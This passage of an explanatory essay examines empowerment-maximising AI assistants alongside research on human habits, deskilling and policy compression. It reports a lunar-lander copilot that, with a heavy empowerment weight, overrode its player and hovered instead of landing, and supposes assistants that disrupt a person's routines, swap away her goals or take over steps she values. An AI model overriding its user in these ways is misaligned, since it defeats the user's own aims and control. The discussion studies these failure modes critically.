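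They also show that a guaranteed minimum does not rank situations correctly. In their example, one situation offers two outcomes that the agent can reach reliably, and another offers three that it can reach less reliably. The first has more empowerment, but the second gives more reward on average. An assistant needs a correct ranking because it has to choose between situations. Raising the guaranteed minimum doesn't help Ines if her breakfast was already far above it.

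### What happened with simulated people

In 2024 Myers and colleagues tested ESR in Du and colleagues' block-moving gridworld. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than the older method but did about equally well. With five, seven and ten blocks, ESR earned the person much more reward, and the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

In Overcooked, the assistant worked beside a simulated cook, a model trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

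| Layout | ESR | Assistant that infers the cook's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Overcooked is a fairly repetitive game, and the assistant helped with the repetition. In one recorded episode, it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was almost full. It followed the cook's lead because that gave the cook's choice of pot more effect. This is encouraging for Ines, but the experiment measured the reward from cooking and not how predictable the cook was, so it does not show which of the two ways of raising the score the assistant used.

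Franzmeyer and colleagues measured predictability. In one of their games, two agents can pick an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same time. With a partner that moved at random, the leading agent had 19% of the maximum possible entropy and earned 4% of the maximum reward, compared with 55% of the entropy and 94% of the reward with a cooperative partner. An assistant rewarded only for the leader's entropy helped about as well as one that shared the leader's reward.

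Making someone less predictable does help in some settings. In the apple game, the leader is predictable when it is stuck waiting for a partner that never comes, whereas Ines is predictable because she has what she wants. An assistant that measures only entropy would treat them alike, because entropy is low in both cases.

Later experiments have mostly extended the idea to new settings, such as the coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to a gridworld in which an assistant maximised one user's effective empowerment. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, compared with a reference assistant such as one that acts at random. If Ines shares her kitchen, the assistant could also reduce her flatmate's empowerment.

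Yang and colleagues also illustrate how easily the two kinds of empowerment are confused. They write that a person in a locked room has more effective empowerment with a key than without one, even if she chooses not to leave. That is true of capacity, but the paper's formula uses the person's actual policy, so a key she is certain never to use adds nothing.

The Overcooked cook, Franzmeyer's leader, and Yang's user and bystander all had fixed policies, so none of them could form or lose a habit. An assistant could still make them less predictable by steering them into situations where those policies produced more varied actions, but these experiments cannot show how a person would respond to repeated disruptions of a routine.

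### The assistant that would not land

An assistant that maximises capacity would resist only the decision in the last row of the kitchen table. If Ines gave away her toaster and her egg pan because she never uses them, she would lose nothing she values, but her capacity would fall. Such an assistant can accept any habit, but it has a reason to oppose decisions that remove options.

Du and colleagues saw this happen in their lunar lander game, where a weight set how much empowerment counted in the copilot's reward. With a small weight, the copilot steadied the craft and helped people land, though some players noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters. With too large a weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which could prevent landing.

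Hovering makes sense for that reward because a steady craft in mid-air can still move in many directions, while one on the ground can't go anywhere. The empowerment term was computed from random simulated futures, so, like capacity, it didn't depend on the player's habits. But the player only wanted to land, which meant giving up every other place the craft could be.

Myers and colleagues give a more serious example in discussing the risks of their method. A family that has a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and the researchers do not want assistants to stand in the way of people having children. The example is more troubling for capacity than for effective empowerment, the measure they use. A family that has always spent August in the same cottage loses no effective empowerment when a trek across Patagonia becomes impractical, because they were never going to go.

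Maximising capacity can also disturb a routine as a side effect. The assistant tries to increase the number of different things Ines could bring about, including things nobody wants, regardless of which breakfast she eats. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals and a board of seven switches unrelated to them. The assistant can let the person either pursue the goals or flip the switches. Over three steps, the switches give her a capacity of 9 bits, while the goals give her only 3.70. An assistant that maximises capacity therefore gives her the switches, and she can no longer reach any of her goals.

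In a kitchen, the equivalent would be removing the cooker to make room for a large set of fridge magnets. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes a related criticism, that channel capacity does not account for bounded rationality. A person with limited time and attention may never think of most of the options included in the measure.

### Looking further ahead

People who favour empowerment as an objective can reasonably reply that the assistants in these examples are short-sighted. Health, skill and savings are useful for almost any later goal, and people often build them up through routines. A far-sighted assistant would therefore protect a habit of exercising, practising or saving, however predictable it was. The same reply applies to the lander. A real spacecraft has limited fuel and its crew have plans for after the landing, so hovering until the tank is empty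 would leave them with no options.

A small calculation shows how the reply works and how much foresight it needs. Suppose Ines moves money into savings every payday without thinking about it. The transfer is certain, so it scores zero. If the assistant disrupted it, she would make a fresh choice each month between saving and spending, and score 1 bit. After twelve months of saving, though, she would have a wider choice each month, worth 3 bits to her score instead of 1. Suppose the discount factor γ only sets how much later months count. The habit then wins if

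2(γ¹² + γ¹³ + …) > 1 + γ + … + γ¹¹

which simplifies to 3γ¹² > 1, or γ above about 0.91 per month. An assistant with a factor of 0.95 would protect her savings, and one with 0.90 would break the habit for the sake of a year of livelier paydays.

Even then, an assistant that maximises effective empowerment values her savings only if she will spend them unpredictably. If everyone knows that she will spend the money on a new boiler, having more options adds nothing to her score. The reply works better if the assistant maximises capacity, which counts what she could do with the money whether or not she does it.

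Franzmeyer and colleagues roughly tested the effect of far-sightedness. An agent wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the assistant could help only by keeping out of the way. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the assistant looked when counting the agent's possible states, and how much weight it gave to later scores. When it gave weight to later scores but looked only a short way ahead, it blocked the entrance, because a corridor offers few places to go. When it also looked far ahead, it moved to a distant square and left the corridor clear.

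The likely explanation is that an agent with twelve steps to spare can walk into the corridor and out again, so going in no longer looks like a loss of choice. That supports the long-horizon reply for options that close and then reopen, but less so for decisions that people cannot reverse, such as having a child. A family might even have more options once the child has grown up, but few parents would give that as their reason for having one.

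Looking further ahead made one method worse. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method in the same corridor. The assistant left the way clear when it looked one step ahead but blocked it when it looked three or twelve steps ahead. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's rough measure of empowerment did not properly separate the assistant's own possible futures from the other agent's.

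The long-horizon reply is harder to apply to Ines's porridge than to savings. Suppose the porridge is no healthier or cheaper than the alternatives, no later option depends on it, and she just likes stirring it while the radio news plays. Under effective empowerment, the routine scores 1.76 bits lower than random picking on every morning that the assistant counts, so giving more weight to later mornings doesn't protect it.

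If an assistant maximises a person's capacity, looking further ahead may make it more likely to disrupt her routines. Suppose she spends twenty minutes cooking porridge every morning. A short-sighted assistant would be indifferent to this, but a far-sighted one would count about 120 hours a year in which she could learn Portuguese or earn some money. If a ready-made breakfast would free that time, the assistant has a reason to push her towards it. The further ahead it looks, the more it favours routines that are useful for something else over those she values for their own sake.

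A defender can answer that the assistant should also learn what Ines enjoys, and use empowerment only to account for the distant future. Du and colleagues likewise suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. This should work well for breakfast, since her wishes at half past seven are easy to guess. But the designers must then decide how much weight to give each bit of empowerment. If the assistant's reward is the value of her breakfast plus a weight times her effective empowerment, the assistant leaves the kitchen alone only while the weight is below about 0.22, or roughly a fifth of a bowl of porridge per bit. Du and colleagues chose the weight for their copilot by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and counting successful landings.

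## When the assistant takes over the predictable steps

An assistant can also leave Ines's habits alone and make the porridge itself. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment has a reason to do this, because the measure discounts later moments. Suppose cooking takes ten predictable steps that add nothing to the measure, and Ines then chooses how to spend the rest of the morning, a choice worth 1 bit. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, that choice counts for only 0.35 bits if she has to cook first, but for the full 1 bit if breakfast is already on the table.

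Ellis and colleagues built their coding assistant on a similar idea. The assistant should write whatever the programmer was obviously going to write and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

### How Empower decides where to stop

The Empower training method needs only finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and treats the text before the cut as what the programmer has typed so far. A language model then estimates the probability of each token (a word or fragment of a word) after the cut. The method multiplies these probabilities in order and keeps the longest continuation whose product stays above 2^(−η), where η is a number the researchers choose. The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop.

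If the model gives the first four tokens after the cut probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.30, their product is 0.89 after three tokens and 0.27 after four. With η at 0.32, the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. Raising η to 4 lowers the threshold to 0.0625, so the assistant learns to write the fourth token too and continue.

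An action's effective empowerment cannot exceed its entropy, so writing text to which the model assigns high probability would have given the programmer little empowerment. The assistant takes over as much of the work as it can while keeping the text's total surprise below η, a limit measured in bits.

The model that estimates the probabilities is given the code so far but not the programming problem. It therefore assigns high probability to what most programs would contain at that point, such as the lines that read the input. Its training text was written by another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, rather than by people, and consists of 4,138 programs, one for each of a set of problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces.

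### Tests on simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write continuations of a fixed or random length. A language model simulated the programmer on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of competitive programming. At each turn, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Empower and with the best alternative in each case.

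| Assistant model | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower came first in all six comparisons, though its two-point lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. Ellis and colleagues also scored solutions by the effort they took, counting each token the programmer writes as five times the effort of one the programmer reads. That is reasonable for competitive programming, but it treats the person's own work purely as effort to be reduced.

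In the user study, each programmer worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then returned to it with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was Empower with η at 4, a setting that people in a pilot study had liked. The other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
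| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference (p = 0.015) and the difference in acceptance (p = 0.0002) are both unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, by 61% to 39%, but with 18 people that could easily be chance.

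These figures are better evidence for restraint by the assistant than for delegating to it. They imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant, and Empower's were about half as long. People preferred the assistant that did less of their work. The study did not cover whether they would have preferred no assistant, or whether they programmed worse afterwards. Both the study and the simulation used short programming exercises, in which boilerplate is a chore.

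### Seven steps or ninety-one

Ellis and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for assistants that act on a person's behalf. Such an assistant would work out when the person was predictably going to do something, and do it automatically.

Suppose the assistant in Ines's kitchen has a record of her mornings in small steps, such as opening the cupboard, taking down the oats and lighting the ring. If she is 97% likely to take each step as usual, given the steps before it, each one uses up 0.044 bits of the budget. At η = 0.32 the assistant takes over 7 steps, which might get the oats and milk into the pan. At η = 4 it takes over 91, which could easily cover the rest of breakfast, including the washing-up.

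| Probability of each usual step | Steps taken over at η = 0.32 | Steps taken over at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 7 |
| 90% | 2 | 26 |
| 97% | 7 | 91 |
| 99% | 22 | 275 |

The more habitual the sequence, the more of it the assistant takes over. If every step were certain, it would never hand control back.

A long takeover is also likely to be wrong somewhere. The probability that Ines would have taken all 91 steps as usual is 0.97 multiplied by itself 91 times, or about 6%. On about fifteen mornings in sixteen, she would have done something differently, perhaps adding raisins or leaving out the salt. Even with 7 steps, she would have changed something on about one morning in five. This causes no trouble during training, because the record includes her changes, and a step with a probability of 3% has a surprisal of 5 bits, which ends the continuation at either setting. But when the assistant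 cooks before she comes downstairs, it has no record of what she would have changed that morning.

The programmers in the study accepted only about 8% of Empower's suggestions in the code editor, but many of the rest took them no more than a glance. A bowl of porridge that Ines didn't want would be a bigger nuisance. She might also eat it anyway, as the people with strong cinema habits ate their stale popcorn, and the assistant would then record another success. Once it does the cooking, it can't see what she would have made for herself, so it has little chance of noticing that she no longer wants porridge.

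Moving from code to kitchens also changes whose behaviour the assistant has to predict. In a summary for general readers, Ellis and colleagues describe training on text that the assistant is confident every human would write. Boilerplate varies little from person to person, but only someone who knows Ines can predict her breakfast. The assistant would therefore need a model of her in particular, and the steps it took over would be the ones most peculiar to her.

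### Routines that assistants already run

Assistants on sale already carry out simple routines. Amazon's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020) announced that customers could choose to let Alexa, the company's voice assistant, turn off lights, start the vacuum cleaner or adjust the heating without asking first. Previously, if Alexa detected that a customer had probably forgotten to turn off the kitchen lights before bed, it reminded the customer.

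Alexa's hunches are on by default, but Alexa acts on them without being asked only if the customer makes them automatic, according to Amazon's help page *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. The newer Alexa+ can learn a customer's preferences and suggest routines. *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (Amazon, 2026) gives the example of a routine that brews coffee when the morning alarm goes off. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says Alexa+ can also start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person.

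Amazon presents all this as convenience and does not mention empowerment measured in bits. The result is close to what Ellis and colleagues propose, except that the customer usually has to agree first. This is a safeguard, but the customer agrees only once for each routine. Someone who accepts the coffee suggestion in July will still get coffee when the alarm goes off in December. They will also no longer handle the filter, the sight of which used to prompt them to measure the coffee.

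### What makes cooking different from boilerplate

Few programmers care who types an import statement, because the finished line is the same either way. With other routines it can matter a great deal who does them, and this doesn't depend on how predictable they are. Ines's routine gives her a bowl of porridge, but she also gets to stir it while the radio news plays, and an assistant can provide only the porridge. Exercise is a more extreme case, because if she does twenty press-ups every evening, the sequence is perfectly predictable but she would get no benefit from a robot doing it for her.

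Taking medicine falls in between. Ines has to swallow the tablet herself, but an assistant could keep track of the time, open the box and bring her the right dose. That would really help someone who takes eight drugs a day. It would also remove most of the steps that tie the tablet to her breakfast, so she might forget it if she spends a week at her sister's without the assistant.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the person seldom needs the displaced skill for anything important. Delegating the porridge easily passes this test, because Ines can have toast if the assistant breaks down. The tablets pass only if the assistant is very reliable, since a missed dose can be serious. But the test covers only what she can still do without the assistant, so a machine that took away the stirring she enjoys would also pass.

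Empower's rule treats all these cases the same. A step that is 97% likely counts as 0.044 bits whether it is part of writing an import statement, doing a press-up or taking a heart tablet. The rule also has no term for what a person keeps by practising. Because the discount factor is zero, the calculation leaves out anything Ines might forget by next year.

### Whether people lose what they delegate

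Habits form through repetition, so a habit may weaken when an assistant takes over the action. There seems to be no direct evidence on this from people who use AI assistants. The available studies measure skill, which can remain after a habit fades. Ines could still be able to make porridge long after the sight of the pan had stopped prompting her to do it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). The centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the doctors used it for some examinations but not others. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one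 adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The patients in the two periods were not quite alike. The difference in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex, but other differences between the patients may explain it. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed significance. However, the count of advanced adenomas did not change.

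A larger trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared after adjustment, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

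Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software much, since it did not help them find more polyps even while it was on. If the Polish result is real, the cause may be more a change of habit than a loss of knowledge. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when software was marking polyps for them, and a doctor who gets used to waiting for the marker may search less widely without it.

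Experiments with learners give clearer results because they assign people to conditions at random. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had several hundred people practise fractions, some with a chatbot that had the answers, and then took the chatbot away without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Chatbot users who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This last comparison is only suggestive because people chose how to use the chatbot, although the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

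The second experiment took only about 15 minutes from the first test to the final problems, so probably no one forgot how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues suspect that people had come to expect instant answers. The chatbot group did skip more problems in the first experiment, but in the second the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes between using an existing skill and forming a new one, and finds that most of the experiments concern skill formation. In a trial with about a thousand school pupils, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. In contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026)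 found that students who had AI while studying did better on a later test without it and kept a smaller advantage a week later, although they were also more likely to break the rules on the first test.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the study closest to Empower's setting, followed competitive programmers on Codeforces through years of practice. Programmers who appeared to rely on AI improved less if they used it in place of their own practice, but not if they used it alongside that practice. The study did not assign programmers to either group, so slower learners may have been more inclined to hand over the work.

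On this evidence, Ines is unlikely to forget how to make porridge. A teenager learning to cook in the same kitchen has more to lose, because the simple, repetitive steps that an assistant can predict most easily are often the ones a beginner needs to practise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems should accept some inefficiency and deliberately leave certain tasks to people so that they keep their skills. In the kitchen, an assistant might cook on weekdays and leave Sundays to the family. Empower's rule would have to change to allow this, because Sunday's steps are just as predictable as those on weekdays.

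### What delegation gives back

The case for delegation is strong where people do not value the routine itself. Ellis and colleagues think their participants liked having an assistant that finished the easy parts and left them the interesting work, and most people have many chores they would gladly give up on those terms. Delegation also does much less harm than disruption. In the earlier example, moving everything in the kitchen cut the value of Ines's breakfast from 0.99 to 0.60. If the assistant makes her porridge instead, she still gets a breakfast worth 1, and has about twenty minutes to spend on something else. If the stirring was worth 0.2 to her, she is better off whenever she values the extra time at more than 0.2.

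For someone with arthritis or a new baby, the time and effort saved could easily be worth more than stirring the oats themselves. Ines may also have decisions that deserve her attention more than oats do, such as whether to take a new job, and an assistant can free up time in her morning to think about them.

The assistant's score also depends on how she spends the time. If she reads the same newspaper in the same chair, that soon becomes predictable too, and the assistant has a reason to read the paper and give her a summary. It will keep taking over new routines as long as she keeps forming them. She can easily stop this if she can switch the assistant off or tell it which routines to leave alone, but she has to tell it because it can't work that out from the probabilities.

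The benefit also depends on how much attention the routine takes. Filling in an expenses form can be predictable and still take a whole evening's concentration, so handing it over frees a lot of attention. Ines can already make porridge while she listens to the news, so handing that over would free very little.

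## What habits save in attention and effort

Ines can follow the radio news while she stirs her porridge because stirring no longer takes much thought. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) studied how often people act while thinking about something else. They gave students wristwatches that chimed every hour, and at each chime the students wrote down what they were doing and what they were thinking about.

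### How much of a day is habit

In the first of two studies, 70 students kept the diary for a day and recorded one action at each chime. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days and could list everything they were doing at the time. Wood and colleagues counted an action as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of the actions in the first study and 43% in the second. The researchers had expected a higher figure in the second study, because someone who can name only one action is likely to name the one that needs attention.

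The share varied widely between activities in the second study.

| Activity | Entries that counted as habits |
|---|---|
| Washing, dressing and grooming | 88% |
| Going to sleep and waking up | 81% |
| Travel | 58% |
| Entertainment and news | 54% |
| Eating, drinking and cooking | 46% |
| School work | 32% |
| Cleaning | 21% |

Students in the first study were thinking about something else 60% of the time when acting out of habit, compared with 29% during other actions. One student who was cooking was thinking that *Friends* would be on in half an hour. The gap was smaller in the second study, at 51% against 36%. Habitual actions might show this gap because they are easier, so Wood and colleagues repeated the comparison within television watching and driving, which counted as habits about half the time. Students were still thinking about something else more often in the habitual cases,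 at 64% against 46%.

There is fairly good evidence that repeating an action in the same place frees attention, but the evidence that it reduces stress is weaker. Students rated their stress at 1.51 on a five-point scale when they were doing only habitual things and 1.59 otherwise, and they were no less tired. The difference in stress is too small to matter much, and it may arise because people do more of their usual things on calm days.

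Later studies give higher figures. *Changing circumstances disrupting habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005) cites a diary study of people outside universities, in which 47% of daily activities recurred almost every day and usually in the same place. In *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues prompted 105 adults in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week, asking separately about starting an action and carrying it out. People started 65% of their actions out of habit and carried out 88% at least partly on autopilot.

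They also intended 76% of what they did. Despite its title, the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) reports that 46% of actions were both intended and started by habit. Subtracting this from the 65% started by habit leaves 19% that people started without intending to.

The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. The student diaries counted actions repeated in the same place, so a daily shower qualified even if the student had to persuade herself to take it each time. Rebar and colleagues asked how automatic an action felt, whether or not the person did it every day. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) appears to cover the same 105 people, who rated from 1 to 7 how far they had decided on the action "automatically" and "without thinking". The average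 rating was 4.34, close to the middle of the scale, so the percentage of actions classed as habits depends heavily on the cutoff. People also find it hard to judge afterwards how little they were thinking.

In *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM²)*, Dutriaux, Clark and colleagues (2023) instead define an action as habitual if a person does it regularly in situations where it is possible, however rare those situations are. By this definition, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as much a habit as turning off the lights when leaving a room, although the student diaries would have left it out.

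None of these percentages can be converted into empowerment, because the formulas use the probability of each action. Checking a phone, for example, can be automatic and frequent but still hard to predict from one minute to the next.

### How long a habit takes to form

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose something healthy to do once a day after a fixed cue. Some ate fruit with lunch, for example, and others ran for 15 minutes before dinner. For 84 days they rated how automatic the action felt, on a scale that ran from 0 to 42. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

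y = a − b e^(−cx)

Here y is the rating on day x, a is the plateau that the ratings approach, b is how far below the plateau the person started, and c is how fast the gap closes. On this curve, early repetitions add more than later ones. Someone who starts at zero and takes 66 days to reach 95% of the plateau reaches half of the plateau after 15 days and about three quarters after 30.

The median time to form a habit in the study was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days. These figures come from only 39 people. Another 43 provided enough data, but the curve did not describe their ratings well, and some of them hardly formed a habit. The longest times are also extrapolations, since nobody took part for more than 84 days. *The Shape of Habits*, which describes an attempt to replicate the study at several centres, raises both points. Missing a single day made no material difference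 in the original study, which should reassure anyone trying to form a habit.

*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four of the studies measured how long a habit took to form. In one, the median for healthy eating was 59 days, with a range from 4 to 335, but that median describes only the 23% of participants who reached the threshold for a habit. In another, a daily stretching habit took an average of 106 days to form for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for those who stretched in the evening. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies at high risk of bias.

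Two months is a reasonable rough estimate of how long a simple daily action takes to become a habit, but people vary widely, and it isn't clear why. In *What Makes a Habit?*, Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a six-month study of 254 people to look for causes. They note that researchers still know relatively little about which factors influence how habits develop.

### Measuring habit by predictability

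In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues studied habits using electronic records, so they did not need to ask people how automatic their actions felt. They analysed over 12 million observations of gym attendance and over 40 million of hand-washing in hospitals. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, the records covered four years of visits by over 30,000 gym members, and nearly 100 shifts in hospitals with over 3,000 staff.

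For each person, the method finds the features of the context that best predict whether they will act. It then tracks how predictable the person becomes over time, since a rise in predictability indicates that a habit is forming. According to ScienceAlert, the time since the last visit helped predict whether people would go to the gym, while the time of day made little difference.

Knowledge at Wharton's *What machine learning reveals about forming a healthy habit* reports that hand-washing became habitual in weeks on average and gym visits in months, though individuals varied too much for a more precise figure. Katy Milkman, one of the researchers, suggests that the speed depends on how complex the action is, how often people repeat it and what reward they get. Hospital staff wash their hands many times in a shift, so they could repeat the action more often in a week than most gymgoers do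 in several months.

Predictability from context is the measure of habit closest to the entropy in the empowerment formulas. Suppose an observer who knows the context gives a new gym member a 50% chance of going on any given day. The entropy of her decision is then 1 bit. Once the observer can predict her decision correctly nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Effective empowerment cannot exceed this entropy, so its upper limit for the decision has fallen by more than half, even though she is just doing what she joined the gym to do.

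Predictability alone does not prove that someone has a habit. Buyalskaya (2021), whose thesis introduced the method, calls the predictable actions "candidates for being habitual". Whether Ines takes an umbrella can be predicted from the weather, for example, even if she decides each time. But the method does seem to detect more than conscientious planning, because once gymgoers had become predictable, they responded much less to an intervention, as one would expect of a habit.

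### Why a limited mind should repeat itself

Habits save effort because people cannot think carefully about everything. In *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, Rebar (2025) points out that someone who deliberated about when to shower would have less capacity left for preparing a big presentation. The psychologists Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman have turned this idea into a mathematical theory called *policy compression*, in which a person gives up some reward for a simpler policy.

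Policy complexity, I(S; A), measures how closely a person's actions depend on the situation. If each bit of it costs effort, Ines should maximise

average Q(s, a) − (1/β) × I(S; A)

Q(s, a) is the value to her of action a in situation s, and β describes how easily she can fit her actions to the situation. β is high for someone who is rested and has time to think, and low for someone holding a crying baby.

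The best policy follows from a short calculation. Write π(a | s) for the probability that she takes action a in situation s, and P(a) for how often she takes it overall. Policy complexity is the average of log[π(a | s) / P(a)], with natural logarithms here because they make the algebra simpler. For the moment, treat P(a) as fixed. In any one situation she then has to choose probabilities that add up to 1 and make this sum as large as possible:

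Σ π(a | s) × { Q(s, a) − (1/β) log[π(a | s) / P(a)] }

At the maximum, she cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This is true only if the expression in curly brackets has the same value for every action she might take. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a | s) gives

π(a | s) = P(a) exp(βQ(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of each action is therefore proportional to how often she usually takes it, multiplied by a factor that grows with its value today. If all actions were equally usual, P(a) would drop out and leave the noisily rational person of Myers and colleagues' theorem.

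Suppose Ines has porridge on 90% of mornings and toast on 10%, but today toast is better by 1 unit. The odds that she has toast today are (0.1/0.9) × e^β. Her probability of having toast is 23% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 3. Toast becomes more likely than porridge once β exceeds about 2.2, because e^β is then greater than 9 and outweighs the nine-to-one odds in favour of porridge.

So far P(a) has been fixed, but it has to match what she actually does over many mornings. Suppose toast is better by 1 unit on one morning in ten and porridge is better by 1 unit on the other nine. Choosing correctly every day would gain her 0.1 units more per morning than always having porridge. At β = 1, the penalty for the policy complexity this requires would be 0.33 units per morning, over three times that gain. The best policy is to have porridge every day, and the same is true for any β below about 2.2.

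At β = 3, some attention is worthwhile, and she should have toast on 55% of the mornings when it is better. This gains her 0.053 units per morning, before subtracting 0.045 for the attention it takes. The 55% is lower than the 69% above because she now has toast on only 6% of all mornings, not 10%, and a less usual action takes more attention to choose.

Eating porridge every morning can therefore be the best choice even for someone who notices that toast would sometimes be nicer. This holds only when the stakes are small. If porridge would make her ill on that one morning in ten, the difference in value would be far larger than 1 unit, and even a distracted person should check.

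### Tests with people and with simulated agents

The theory also predicts that unusual actions take longer to choose, because they require a larger departure from the usual probabilities. With those probabilities fixed at 90% for porridge and 10% for toast, and β at 3, Ines's choice requires 1.45 bits of information about the situation on a toast morning but only 0.12 bits on a porridge morning.

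Hick's classic studies of reaction time found that response time increased roughly linearly with people's uncertainty about which response they would need. Wood and Rünger describe an experiment in which people made a series of choices about how to travel. Those with a strong habit of cycling or driving considered fewer alternatives and looked up less information, mostly about their usual option. Making people pay more attention to the decision led them to choose alternatives more often for a while, but they then went back to their habitual choice.

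Lai and Gershman tested policy compression more directly in experiments published in 2024. People favoured the actions they took most often overall, at the expense of fitting each action to its situation. They did so more when they had more to remember and when they had less time to respond. The formula predicts both effects if mental load and time pressure lower β.

Tiredness might also make people act more out of habit, but the evidence from daily life is thin. McLaurin and colleagues found that people acted slightly more habitually when they were sleepier than usual. Each extra point on a ten-point sleepiness scale was associated with an increase of only 0.14 points on a seven-point habit scale, and sleepiness explained about 2% of the variation. People who were generally sleepier than others did not act more habitually.

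Rebar describes a 2017 paper in which people with an incentive to perform well tended to set aside their habits and act more deliberately, and those who did so performed worse than those who relied on habit. This result is harder to explain with policy compression, because in that theory paying more attention to the situation takes effort but should never reduce the reward. Skilled movements may be an exception because deliberate control can disrupt them, and the theory does not include this effect.

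Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same trade-off in simulated agents that learn by trial and error. Their algorithm keeps a running average of how often the agent takes each action across all situations. It then reduces the reward for each action by an amount that depends on how much more likely the action was in that situation than on average. The reduction is zero for an action that the agent takes everywhere and large for one that it reserves for a particular square on the map.

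Wu and Sims had agents cross either a frozen lake with holes in it or a path along a cliff. When they increased the penalty for complexity, the agents used simpler policies and earned less reward. The agents still adapted most closely to their position where a mistake would be worst, such as next to a hole or just above the cliff. Similarly, a person might give little thought to breakfast but read the label on a medicine bottle.

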